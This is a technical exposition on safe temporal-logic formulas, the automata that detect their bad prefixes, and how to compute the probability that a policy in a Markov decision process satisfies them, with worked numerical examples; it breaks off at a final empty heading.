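The syntactic fragment captures exactly the safe properties only on infinite traces. Cimatti and colleagues show that on finite traces, X and R together with weak next can express every LTLf formula. For example, F p is equivalent to p R (p ∨ X⊤). This formula requires every position up to the first p to either satisfy p or have a next position. The last position has no next position, so p must hold somewhere. If the fragment keeps weak next but drops X, it again captures exactly the safe properties.

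### Combining safe formulas

If φ and ψ are safe, then so is φ ∧ ψ. Any trace that violates φ ∧ ψ violates φ or ψ, so it has a bad prefix for that formula, which is also a bad prefix for φ ∧ ψ. Designers can therefore add safe rules to a safe specification one at a time, and it stays safe. Adalat and colleagues use conjunctions to divide a shared rule among several agents. Each agent receives its own safe formula, and the conjunction of these formulas must imply the shared rule.

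φ ∨ ψ is safe too. A trace that violates it violates both parts and so has a bad prefix for each. The longer of the two prefixes is bad for both formulas, and hence for the disjunction. This argument needs a finite number of parts. F p amounts to the infinite disjunction p ∨ X p ∨ XX p ∨ …, in which every part is safe, but there may be no longest bad prefix among infinitely many.

Negation does not preserve safety, since G¬p is safe and its negation F p is not. Implication may not preserve safety either, because φ → ψ is equivalent to ¬φ ∨ ψ. Let s mean "the sensor works" and c mean "there is a collision". The formula G s → G¬c says that if the sensor always works, there is never a collision. Suppose the sensor has worked so far and a collision occurs at step 5. The trace could still satisfy the formula, because the sensor could fail at step 100, which would make the implication true. If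 the sensor works forever, the trace violates the formula but has no bad prefix, so the formula is not safe.

A designer who wants a safe rule can write ¬c W ¬s instead, which forbids collisions until the sensor first fails. A collision at step 5, before any sensor failure, then breaks the rule whatever the sensor does later.

### The bad-prefix automaton

For every safe formula, some deterministic finite automaton (DFA) accepts exactly the bad prefixes. A DFA has finitely many states, one of which is the start state, and reads a finite trace one label at a time. Its current state and the next label determine its next state. It accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. If the DFA for bad prefixes accepts a trace, that trace has violated the formula.

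The automaton for G(w → X¬w) needs to track only whether the last label contained w and whether a violation has happened. It starts in q₀.

| Automaton state | Next state after ∅ | Next state after {w} |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ (last label without w, or no label yet) | q₀ | q₁ |
| q₁ (last label with w) | q₀ | q₂ |
| q₂ (violated, accepting) | q₂ | q₂ |

On the word ∅ {w} ∅ {w} {w} ∅, the automaton moves as follows.

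| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ∅ | {w} | ∅ | {w} | {w} | ∅ |
| State after reading it | q₀ | q₁ | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ | q₂ |

The first two warnings are harmless because an empty label separates them. At position 4 the automaton reaches q₂, so the first five labels form a minimal bad prefix. The automaton can never leave q₂, since no later label can undo the violation. Adalat and colleagues' definition requires the set of bad states to be absorbing in this way.

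An infinite trace satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton never reaches q₂ while reading it. This turns a question about an infinite sequence of labels into one about reaching a state, which is why methods for computing the satisfaction probability combine the automaton with the system.

Formulas with deadlines need more states. For F≤10 p, the automaton has to count the labels without p, so it needs thirteen states: eleven for the counts from 0 to 10, one for "satisfied" and one for "violated".

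### How large the automaton can become

Kupferman and Vardi construct the bad-prefix automaton in two steps. The first translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces. This automaton is nondeterministic, meaning that it can have several possible next states for the same label. It accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often. Its size can be exponential in the length of the formula.

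The second step builds a DFA that tracks all the states the Büchi automaton could be in after a prefix. The prefix is bad if the Büchi automaton accepts no continuation from any of these states. Since m states have 2ᵐ subsets, this step can add a second exponential. For a formula of length n, the DFA has at most 2^(2^(O(n))) states, where O(n) means at most a constant times n.

Kupferman and Vardi show that a double exponential is sometimes unavoidable. Their example amounts to a rule about sequences of the symbols 0, 1, # and &. If & occurs, the k symbols after the first & must form a k-bit string that has not occurred earlier between two # signs. For k = 2, the sequence #00#01#10#11#& is already a bad prefix, because it uses every two-bit string.

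An automaton that recognises such prefixes has to record which of the 2ᵏ strings have occurred. There are 2^(2ᵏ) possible sets of strings, which is 16 for k = 2, 256 for k = 3 and 65,536 for k = 4. An LTL formula whose length grows only with the square of k can express the rule.

For verification, a smaller automaton is often enough. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton tight if it accepts all bad prefixes, and fine if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every violating trace. For example, a fine automaton for G p could wait one more step after p fails before accepting. Kupferman and Lampert constructed a fine automaton of only exponential size for every safe LTL formula in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*. Until then, it was an open question whether one of reasonable size always existed.

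In the example with bit strings, a nondeterministic fine automaton can guess which earlier string will return after the & and store only that one. A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so it has to store the whole set of used strings, even if it may report the violation late, because any unused string might still follow when it reads the &. Kupferman and Gal Vardi need a deterministic automaton to combine a formula with a Markov chain, so the saving from fine automata does not carry over directly to the probability calculation.

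These are worst cases. The rule about warnings needs three states.

### Deciding whether a formula is safe

An algorithm can test whether an LTL formula is safe even if it lies outside the syntactic fragment. The method, which Kupferman and Vardi attribute essentially to Sistla, has three steps:

1. Translate the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton.
2. Remove every state from which the automaton accepts no trace, and make all remaining states accepting.
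3. Check whether every trace that the new automaton accepts satisfies the original formula.

The second step adds the missing limits, so the new automaton accepts exactly the traces without a bad prefix. The formula is safe if and only if all of these traces satisfy it. For p U q, the new automaton accepts {p} {p} {p} …, which violates the formula, so p U q is not safe.

Deciding whether an LTL formula is safe is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. The known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time. Deciding whether an LTL formula is a liveness formula is harder. Kupferman and Gal Vardi proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. An earlier paper had claimed that polynomial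 memory was enough, but they did not find its proof convincing.

### Informative bad prefixes

A bad prefix makes a violation certain, but a user may not be able to see why from the prefix alone. Kupferman and Vardi give the example G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)). The inner conjunction requires q to be both true and false at the next step, which is impossible, so the formula is equivalent to G p. The single label ∅ is therefore a bad prefix, but to see this a user has to notice a contradiction about a step that has not happened yet.

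A prefix is informative if it contains everything needed to show that the negated formula is true. To check this, we write down what the negation requires at each position and carry any unmet requirements to the next. The prefix is informative if no requirements remain at the end. The negation of G(w → X¬w) is F(w ∧ X w). On the prefix ∅ {w} {w}, the requirements develop as follows.

| Position | Label | Requirement | What happens to it |
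|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | F(w ∧ X w) | passes on to position 1 |
| 1 | {w} | F(w ∧ X w) | w is true here, and w must also be true at position 2 |
| 2 | {w} | w | true, nothing remains |

The prefix is informative and minimal, so the explanation is complete as soon as the violation is certain. For G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)), the negation is F(¬p ∧ (X¬q ∨ Xq)). After the label ∅, the requirement about q at the next step remains, so the prefix is not informative. Any further label settles it, so ∅ ∅ is informative.

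Kupferman and Vardi divide safe formulas into three classes on this basis:

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| intentionally safe | every bad prefix is informative | G p |
| accidentally safe | every violating trace has an informative bad prefix | G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)) |
| pathologically safe | some violating trace has no informative bad prefix | [G(q ∨ FG p) ∧ G(r ∨ FG¬p)] ∨ G q ∨ G r |

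The last formula is equivalent to G q ∨ G r. If G q and G r were both false, the part in square brackets could be true only if p were eventually always true and also eventually always false, which is impossible. The 2010 copy of the paper prints GF in place of FG. That version is not safe, because any prefix can be extended to a trace that satisfies it by alternating p between true and false forever.

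With FG, the negated formula contains requirements such as GF¬p, "p is false infinitely often", which no finite prefix can settle. The negation of a formula in the syntactic fragment contains only ∧, ∨, X, U and propositions, and if such a negation is true of a trace, a finite prefix is enough to show it. Formulas in the fragment are therefore never pathologically safe. For formulas outside it, Kupferman and Vardi's test for pathological safety needs only polynomial memory.

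## How a policy assigns probabilities to sets of infinite paths

For most systems, we cannot find the probability that a policy satisfies a rule by adding up the probabilities of the paths that satisfy it, because every single infinite path has probability zero. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. A particular sequence of results has probability at most ½ⁿ for every n, so its probability is zero. The set of sequences that begin with heads has probability ½, while the set of sequences that never contain two heads in a row has probability 0, even though both sets consist of uncountably many sequences with probability zero each.

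The machine is partly an exception. Once it has finished, it stays in s₂ with probability 1, so a path that finishes can have positive probability. If it instead went from s₂ back to s₀ to start a new job, every infinite path would have probability zero under "always cool". Each visit to s₀ would multiply a path's probability by at most 0.7, and each step from s₁ to s₁ would multiply it by 0.1.

The solution is to assign probabilities to the finite beginnings of paths first, and then extend them to sets of infinite paths.

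### The induced Markov chain

Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no actions. If the policy is memoryless, the chain has the same states as the MDP. Its transition probabilities are averages over the available actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each one. For the machine, only the transitions from s₁ depend on the policy:

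| Policy | s₁ to s₀ | s₁ to s₁ | s₁ to s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cool | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| always push | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| fair coin at each warning | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

The policy "push at the first warning and cool at every later one" does not fit in this table because it needs memory. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (Wells, Kavraki and colleagues, 2020) describes the general construction, in which the states of the chain are the finite paths of the MDP. From the finite path "s₀ continue s₁", the chain moves to "s₀ continue s₁ push s₂" with probability 0.6 and to "s₀ continue s₁ push s₁" with probability 0.4. In the second case the policy cools next, so the machine returns to s₀ with probability 0.9. Each state of the chain contains the whole history, so the next transition depends only on the current state, as a Markov chain requires. The disadvantage is that the chain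 has infinitely many states and never visits the same one twice.

A smaller chain is often enough. In *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi and Soudjani (2020) give a policy its own memory state, a rule for updating it, and a rule for choosing an action from the memory and the system state. The policy above only has to remember whether a warning has come, so pairing the machine's three states with the two memory values gives a chain with six states.

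### The probability of a finite path

Let h = x₀ a₀ x₁ … aₙ₋₁ xₙ be a finite path, and let hₜ be its beginning up to the state xₜ. We write π(a | hₜ) for the probability that the policy takes action a after hₜ. The probability of h is the product, over all steps t from 0 to n − 1, of

π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁).

The first factor comes from the policy and the second from the system. Ding and colleagues also allow a random start state, whose probability is another factor. The machine always starts in s₀, so this factor is 1.

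Consider the path s₀ s₁ s₀ s₂ in which the agent cools at the warning. Its probability depends on the policy:

| Policy | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| always cool | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.018 |
| fair coin at each warning | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
| push first, cool later | 0.2 × 0 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0 |

Several paths can have the same sequence of states. Under the coin policy, s₀ s₁ s₁ can occur with "cool", with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or with "push", with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04. The state sequence therefore has probability 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, which equals the 0.2 × 0.25 given by the chain in the first table.

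### Cylinder sets and the σ-algebra

The cylinder set of a finite path h, written Cyl(h), is the set of all infinite paths that begin with h. Its probability is the probability of h. For example, under "always cool", the infinite paths that begin with s₀ s₁ s₀ s₂ have a total probability of 0.018.

These probabilities are consistent with each other. Under "always cool", the paths that begin s₀ s₁ have probability 0.2. Those that continue to s₀ have probability 0.18 and those that continue to s₁ have probability 0.02, which sum to 0.2. The probabilities always add up this way because the policy's probabilities for the next action sum to 1, and so do the transition probabilities for each action.

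We call a set of paths finitely determined if, for some fixed n, the first n steps of a path decide whether it belongs to the set. When the MDP has finitely many states and actions, these sets are the finite unions of cylinder sets. "The machine finishes within three steps" is an example. Under "always cool", it has four parts that do not overlap:

| Path begins | Probability |
|---|---|
| s₀ s₂ | 0.1 |
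| s₀ s₀ s₂ | 0.07 |
| s₀ s₀ s₀ s₂ | 0.049 |
| s₀ s₁ s₀ s₂ | 0.018 |
| Total | 0.237 |

The set "the machine eventually finishes" is the union of the sets "the machine finishes within n steps" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is not finitely determined, because a machine that is still working after n steps may finish later. To include such sets, we need a σ-algebra, a collection of sets that contains the set of all paths and is closed under complements and countable unions. The σ-algebra generated by the cylinder sets is the smallest one containing them all, and we call its members measurable.

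A set containing a single infinite path is measurable because it is the intersection of the cylinder sets of all the path's prefixes. Some sets of paths are not measurable, so we have to check that a set is measurable before we discuss its probability. Ding and colleagues note that the set of paths that satisfy an LTL formula is always measurable.

### The extension theorem

Carathéodory's extension theorem lets us extend the probabilities from finitely determined sets to all measurable sets. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) gives two conditions for applying it. The starting collection must be closed under basic set operations such as intersection and difference, and the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint sets must equal the sum of their probabilities. Finitely determined sets and their probabilities meet both conditions.

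The theorem also requires the probabilities to be continuous at the empty set. This means that if A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are finitely determined sets, each containing the next, and no path belongs to all of them, then their probabilities must approach zero.

This condition holds automatically when there are finitely many states and actions. If none of the sets is empty, we can build a path that belongs to all of them. Only finitely many first steps are possible, so at least one of them begins some path in each Aₙ. We fix that step, choose the second step in the same way, and continue forever. Each Aₙ depends on only finitely many steps, so the resulting path lies in all of them. Therefore, if no path belongs to all the sets, at least one of them is empty and has probability zero.

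With infinitely many states, the condition can fail if the probabilities for a single step do not form a genuine probability distribution. Suppose a system jumps from its start state to some natural number, and let Aₙ be the set of paths whose first jump leads to a number greater than n. None of these sets is empty, but no path belongs to all of them. An attempt to choose the number uniformly would give each natural number probability 0 and the whole set probability 1. Each Aₙ would then have probability 1, so the condition would fail. This cannot happen with a genuine probability distribution over the natural numbers, because the probability of a number greater than n must approach 0 as n grows.

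The extended probability is countably additive, so we can calculate the probabilities of events that depend on infinitely many steps as limits. For example, under "always cool", the machine works forever with probability zero, even though it does so on uncountably many paths. From s₀, it finishes at the next step with probability 0.1. From s₁, it returns to s₀ and then finishes with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So from either state, it finishes within two steps with probability at least 0.09. The probability that it is still working after 2k steps is therefore at most 0.91ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

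### Why the result is unique

The cylinder probabilities determine the probability of every measurable set. Marion proves this with the π-λ theorem. Suppose two probability measures agree on all finitely determined sets. The sets on which they agree are closed under complements and countable unions of disjoint sets. Since the finitely determined sets are closed under intersection, the theorem implies that the measures agree on the whole σ-algebra.

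Closure under intersection matters because, without it, the probabilities of the sets in a collection may not determine the probabilities of their intersections. Suppose a system gives a warning with probability ½ at each of steps 1 and 2. The probability that it breaks a rule against two warnings in a row is ¼ if the warnings are independent, but ½ if the second always copies the first. Cylinder sets avoid this ambiguity because each one specifies the whole beginning of a path.

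### Randomised policies

A policy can randomise at each decision, or once at the start. For example, one policy for the machine tosses a fair coin at each warning to choose between "cool" and "push". Another tosses a fair coin once, before the run, and then always cools or always pushes. Both policies cool at the first warning with probability ½. But the path s₀ s₁ s₀ s₁ s₀, with "cool" at both warnings, has probability 0.0081 under the first policy and 0.0162 under the second, because it requires two favourable tosses under the first and only one under the second.

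The second policy depends on a coin toss that is not recorded in the path, so it appears to fall outside the definition of a policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy with such private memory gives paths the same probabilities as some policy that depends only on the path. Their proof averages the policy's choices over the probability distribution of the memory given the path so far. For the machine, this gives the policy "toss a coin at the first warning and repeat the same action at every later one", which depends only on the path. It gives every finite path the same probability as the policy with the hidden toss does. Because the extension is unique, the two policies also give every measurable set of infinite paths the same probability.

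Wells and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, since these are enough to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Randomising becomes useful when the agent must maximise reward while keeping the satisfaction probability above a threshold. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues study this problem for finite MDPs in which the total undiscounted reward converges and a best policy exists. They show that the agent can then achieve the best result by choosing randomly, once at the start, between at most two deterministic policies. These policies may need memory, but only to track the state of the bad-prefix automaton.

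The paper's appendix also compares policies by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same measurable set of paths. If a policy follows π for the whole run with probability 1 − r, and some other policy otherwise, its distance from π is at most r. Its probability of satisfying any LTL formula therefore differs from π's by at most r.

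### Continuous states

When states are points in a continuous space, even finite paths usually have probability zero. Suppose the level of a tank is a number between 0 and 1, and the next level is uniformly distributed between 0 and the present one. If the tank starts full, any particular next level, such as 0.6, has probability zero. We therefore have to ask for the probability that the level falls in a given region at each step. The probability that it is above ½ at both of the next two steps is

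∫ (x − ½)/x dx from x = ½ to x = 1, which equals ½(1 − ln 2), or about 0.153.

Here x is the level after one step, and (x − ½)/x is the probability that the next level is also above ½. The probability of a longer sequence of regions is given by nested integrals, one for each step. If the actions are continuous, there are also integrals over the policy's choices.

For these integrals to exist, the transition probabilities must form a Markov kernel. This means that each state and action determines a probability measure over next states, and that the probability of landing in any fixed measurable region is a measurable function of the state and action. In Euclidean space, the measurable regions are usually the Borel sets, which form the smallest σ-algebra containing all open sets.

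A kernel does not require a probability density. Kazemi and Soudjani give the example of a cart that balances a pole. The four coordinates of the state are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Random disturbances affect only the angular velocity, so the present state and the force on the cart determine the other three coordinates of the next state. The possible next states therefore lie on a line in four-dimensional space. A line has zero four-dimensional volume, so no density on that space can describe the transition, but the kernel still gives every region a probability.

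The policy has to be measurable too. If it pushed the cart left exactly when the state lay in some non-measurable set, the probability of pushing left could be undefined. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require the policy to be measurable for each history length, and the labelling function to be measurable. Kazemi and Soudjani use a wider class, the universally measurable policies. This helps with optimisation because choosing the best action in every state can produce a policy that is universally measurable but not Borel measurable.

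Reed and Lahijanian state that the paths under a policy have well-defined probabilities, but they do not require policies to be measurable. If a policy is not measurable, these probabilities may be undefined. Adding the requirement fixes this. A policy that depends only on which of finitely many measurable regions the system has visited, and in what order, is always measurable.

### The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem

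Hamel-De le Court and colleagues refer to textbooks for the construction of probabilities over infinite paths. The general result behind it is the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which applies to a sequence of Markov kernels, each giving the distribution of the next point from all the points so far. The theorem guarantees that, for each starting point, exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences agrees with these kernels at every finite length. To apply it to an MDP, we let the points alternate between states and actions. The policy provides the kernels for the actions, and the system provides those for the states. Because the kernels may depend on the whole history, the theorem covers policies with memory.

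Marion's proof again uses Carathéodory's theorem, but the earlier argument for continuity at the empty set does not work here, because there can be infinitely many possible first steps. The new argument works with probabilities instead:

1. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be finitely determined sets, each containing the next, and suppose that their probabilities all stay above some ε > 0.
2. The probability of each Aₙ is the average, over the first random point x₁, of its probability given x₁. These conditional probabilities decrease as n grows, and the average of their limits is at least ε.
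3. At least one x₁ must therefore have a limit of at least ε, so every Aₙ still has probability at least ε after this x₁.
4. Repeating the argument gives x₂, x₃ and so on. Once the sequence is long enough to decide whether it belongs to Aₙ, the conditional probability of Aₙ is either 0 or 1. It is at least ε, so it must be 1.

The sequence therefore belongs to every Aₙ. It follows that if no path belongs to all the sets, their probabilities must approach zero.

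Marion wrote the proof in the proof assistant Lean, so a computer has checked it. An earlier computer-checked proof by Hölzl used the same space at every step. Marion's proof lets the space change, which suits paths that alternate between states and actions. It also constructs the probabilities of future paths from every finite history. This is useful for continuous states, where a particular history usually has probability zero, so we cannot find a conditional probability by dividing by it.

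The theorem holds for all measurable spaces, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that states and actions form standard Borel spaces, a class that includes Euclidean space and its Borel subsets. They do so partly because their proof about private memory needs the conditional distribution of the memory given the path so far. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) shows how to obtain such distributions as kernels when the variable, here the memory, takes values in a standard Borel space.

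## The probability that a policy satisfies a safe formula

A policy gives a probability to every measurable set of infinite paths. The probability that it satisfies a formula φ is the probability of one such set, the paths whose traces satisfy φ. For a fixed policy and start state we write

Pr(φ) = Pr({ω | L(ω) ⊨ φ})

and call this number the satisfaction probability of φ. Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives the same definition for Markov chains, with an arbitrary set of traces in place of the formula. Under "always cool", the rule "never two warnings in a row" has satisfaction probability 5/6, or about 0.833.

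Reed and Lahijanian write the definition as P(ω ∈ Ω | ω ⊨ φ), where Ω is the set of infinite paths under the policy. The vertical bar has to be read as "such that", as in the description of a set, although inside P(…) it usually means "given that". Read as a conditional probability, the expression would be the probability that a path belongs to Ω, given that it satisfies φ. Every path of the system belongs to Ω, so this would be 1 for any formula that the policy has some chance of satisfying, and undefined for the rest. For the machine, it would be 1 instead of 5/6. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by putting braces around the set.

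### Adding up the shortest violations

The definition makes sense only if the set of satisfying paths is measurable. For a safe formula it is, because every violating trace has a bad prefix. A finite path is bad if its trace is a bad prefix of φ, and it is a shortest bad path if none of its proper prefixes is bad. We assume the MDP has finitely many states and actions.

1. Every path that violates φ begins with a bad finite path, because φ is safe. It therefore begins with exactly one shortest bad path.
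2. Every infinite path that begins with a bad path violates φ. The violating paths are therefore the union of the cylinder sets of the shortest bad paths.
3. There are only countably many finite paths, so this is a countable union of measurable sets and is itself measurable. So is its complement, the set of satisfying paths.
4. The cylinder sets in the union do not overlap. If an infinite path lay in two of them, one shortest bad path would be a proper prefix of the other, which the definition excludes.

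Countable additivity then gives the formula

Pr(φ) = 1 − Σ Pr(h), where h ranges over the shortest bad paths.

For the machine under "always cool", the shortest bad paths end at the first pair of successive warnings.

| Transitions | Shortest bad paths of this length | Their probability | Probability of no violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | s₀ s₁ s₁ | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 3 | s₀ s₀ s₁ s₁ | 0.014 | 0.966 |
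| 4 | s₀ s₀ s₀ s₁ s₁ and s₀ s₁ s₀ s₁ s₁ | 0.0098 + 0.0036 | 0.9526 |

Before the final pair of warnings, the machine can return to s₀ any number of times, either by staying there (probability 0.7) or by giving one warning and cooling down (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). The shortest bad paths with k such returns have total probability 0.88ᵏ × 0.02. Summing over all k ≥ 0 gives 0.02/(1 − 0.88) = 1/6, so the satisfying paths have total probability 5/6.

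With continuous states there are uncountably many finite paths, so step 3 fails as it stands. Grouping violating paths by their label sequences instead of their state sequences fixes this, because there are countably many finite label sequences. If the labelling function is measurable, the set of paths whose trace begins with a given label sequence is also measurable. The set of violating paths is the union of these sets over all minimal bad prefixes.

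### The limit from above

The last column of the table leads to a second formula. Let Aₙ be the set of paths that have no bad prefix within the first n transitions. Each Aₙ contains the next, and for a safe formula a path satisfies φ exactly when it belongs to all of them. The probabilities of the sets therefore fall towards the satisfaction probability:

Pr(φ) = lim Pr(Aₙ) as n → ∞.

For the machine they continue like this:

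| Transitions n | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pr(Aₙ) | 0.8967 | 0.8554 | 0.8343 | 0.8333 |

Every value is an upper bound on 5/6, so stopping the calculation early makes the policy look safer than it is. In this example the excess shrinks by about a tenth at each transition, but other systems can converge much more slowly.

The limit formula can give the wrong probability for an LTL formula that is not safe. For example, F w, "there is a warning at some point", has no bad prefixes, so the limit would be 1. Its actual probability from s₀ is 2/3, because the machine leaves s₀ for a warning with probability 0.2 and for the finished state with probability 0.1.

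Formulas that are not safe also define measurable sets, a result that goes back to Moshe Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985). The proof is by induction on the formula. Whether an atomic proposition holds at position i depends only on the state there, "not" and "and" correspond to complements and intersections, and X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1. A path satisfies φ U ψ at i if, for some j ≥ i, ψ holds at j and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j, so the set is a countable union of finite intersections. These formulas differ from safe ones in how many limits it takes to calculate their probability. For example, GF w requires a later warning after every position, so its set is an intersection of infinitely many infinite unions, and a single decreasing sequence of finite checks is no longer enough.

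### Every possible path, or probability one

Adalat and colleagues say that a policy satisfies φ only if every path it can generate satisfies φ, rather than using the probability that φ is satisfied. A policy can generate a path if each of the path's actions and transitions has positive probability. This definition is the probabilistic counterpart of game-based shields, in which an opponent may pick any outcome.

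In a model with countably many states and actions, a policy satisfies a safe formula φ, meaning that every possible path satisfies φ, if and only if Pr(φ) = 1. First suppose that every possible path satisfies φ. An impossible path contains a step of probability zero, so it lies in the cylinder set of a finite path with probability zero. There are countably many such cylinder sets, so their union has probability zero and Pr(φ) = 1. Now suppose that some possible path violates φ. It has a bad finite prefix h, whose probability is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Every path that begins with h violates φ, so Pr(φ) ≤ 1 − Pr(h) < 1.

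The second half of the proof uses safety, and without it the equivalence can fail. For a fair coin flipped forever, "eventually heads" has probability 1. But the all-tails sequence violates the formula, and it is possible because each flip can come up tails. This sequence has no bad prefix, so no cylinder set of positive probability around it consists entirely of violating sequences.

The equivalence fails for continuous states, even when the formula is safe. Suppose a new water level is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at every step, and the rule is that the level is never exactly 0.6. The rule holds with probability 1, because each step breaks it with probability 0 and there are countably many steps. Whether every possible path satisfies the rule depends on what "possible" means. If each next level must have positive probability, there are no possible paths, because every single level has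 probability 0. Every policy then satisfies every formula, because no path violates it. If a level counts as possible when the levels near it have positive probability, then 0.6 is possible and some possible paths break the rule. Adalat and colleagues assume finitely many states, so neither problem arises, but anyone applying their definition to a continuous system should instead require that the formula hold with probability 1.

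Requiring probability 1 has a practical advantage in finite systems. Kupferman and Gal Vardi recall an older result that whether an LTL formula has probability 1, or probability 0, depends only on which transitions are possible and not on their exact probabilities. A designer can therefore tell that "always cool" doesn't satisfy the rule with probability 1 just from knowing that a warning can repeat, without measuring how often it does. For any standard between 0 and 1, the exact probabilities matter.

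### Thresholds

When no policy can satisfy a formula with probability 1, the designer can require a lower minimum probability instead. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write P≥λ(φ) for the requirement that φ hold with probability at least λ from the initial state. The "always cool" policy meets P≥0.8 for the rule about warnings but fails P≥0.9.

Reed and Lahijanian instead require the probability of violation to be less than a number p. If λ = 1 − p, the two requirements differ only when the probability of violation is exactly p, which the first allows and the second does not. For p = 1/6, "always cool" meets the first requirement but not the second. For p = 0, the second requirement excludes every policy, even one that never breaks the rule, because no probability is less than zero.

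Each path satisfies or violates φ, but a threshold applies to the policy as a whole, so a single run cannot confirm it. About one run in six under "always cool" contains two successive warnings, which is compatible with P≥0.8. A run without a violation so far is even weaker evidence, because a violation may come later. A single run can only rule out λ = 1, which it does if it violates φ.

Cutting runs short biases the estimate upward because it misses later violations. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 runs of ten transitions each to check whether a policy meets P≥0.85. On average, about 897 of the runs will show no violation, so the policy seems to meet the bound. But Pr(Aₙ) is 0.851 after 22 transitions and falls below 0.85 at the 23rd, so the engineer needs longer runs. More runs of ten transitions would only give a more precise estimate of Pr(A₁₀), which is higher than the probability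 that the policy satisfies the formula.

If the model is known and the threshold is not met, a finite calculation can always show this, because when Pr(φ) < λ, Pr(Aₙ) drops below λ at some n. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de Le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes safe formulas with thresholds as having finite witnesses for violation but not for satisfaction. The witness is a finite part of the tree of possible runs together with its probabilities, not one run.

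Confirming a threshold requires some extra knowledge about the future. In the example, a finished machine gives no more warnings, so a run that finishes without a violation cannot violate the formula later. The probability of such runs reaches 0.802 after 31 transitions, which confirms P≥0.8.

### A threshold at every visited state

The satisfaction probability changes as a run unfolds. Under "always cool" it is 5/6 at the start and 1 once the machine has finished without a violation. On a first warning it is 0.75, because the machine must get back to s₀ without a second warning (0.9) and then satisfy the rule from there (5/6). The value at s₀ is the probability-weighted average of the values one step later, 0.7 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 5/6. "Always cool" therefore meets a threshold of 0.8 at the start but has a 0.2 probability of falling below it after one step.

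Some designers want the stronger guarantee, which Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) can express. In PCTL, P≥q(…) is true or false in each state, so it can appear inside another temporal formula. Each temporal operator needs its own threshold, so PCTL does not allow G(w → X¬w) as written, because X appears inside G without one. Designers can instead store the state of the bad-prefix automaton in the model and add a proposition b, "broken", that is true from the first violation on. The rule then becomes G¬b, and the ordinary threshold is P≥0.8(G¬b).

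The path formula G P≥0.8(G¬b) holds on a path if the chance of keeping the rule is at least 0.8 at every state on it. Under "always cool", a path satisfies the formula only if it has no warnings, since the chance is 0.75 as soon as one appears. This happens with probability 1/3. If we lower the inner threshold to 0.75, isolated warnings become acceptable and the probability rises to 5/6.

With an outer threshold of 1, P≥1(G P≥0.8(G¬b)) allows no violations and the 0.8 has no effect, which a designer may not intend. Once the rule is broken, the chance of keeping it is 0, so a path with a violation cannot satisfy G P≥0.8(G¬b). Ohlmann and colleagues prove a general form of this result for a fragment they call Continuing PCTL. The formula P≥1(P≥0.8(G¬b) W b) requires a chance of 0.8 only while the rule is intact. No policy for the machine satisfies it, because at a first warning "push" gives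 a 0.6 chance of keeping the rule and "cool" gives at most 0.75.

The policy with the highest satisfaction probability may also be the wrong one for a nested requirement. Ohlmann and colleagues construct a choice between two routes, with the threshold 7/12 for both the inner and the outer probability:

| Route | What can happen | Chance of avoiding the bad event | Chance of never entering a state below 7/12 |
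|---|---|---|---|
| first | with probability ½ safe forever, otherwise a state where the bad event has probability ½ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| second | with probability 2/3 safe forever, otherwise the bad event | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The second route meets the nested requirement. The first is safer overall but fails it, because half of its runs pass through a state from which the chance of staying safe is only ½.

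This expressiveness makes computation harder. It is an open question whether an algorithm can always decide if a suitable policy exists for the whole safe fragment of PCTL, when policies may use memory and randomness. For Continuing PCTL, Ohlmann and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a safe policy if the requirement could also be met with slightly higher thresholds. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli build a shield for the same fragment, so that an agent respects nested thresholds while it learns.

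### Runs that never end

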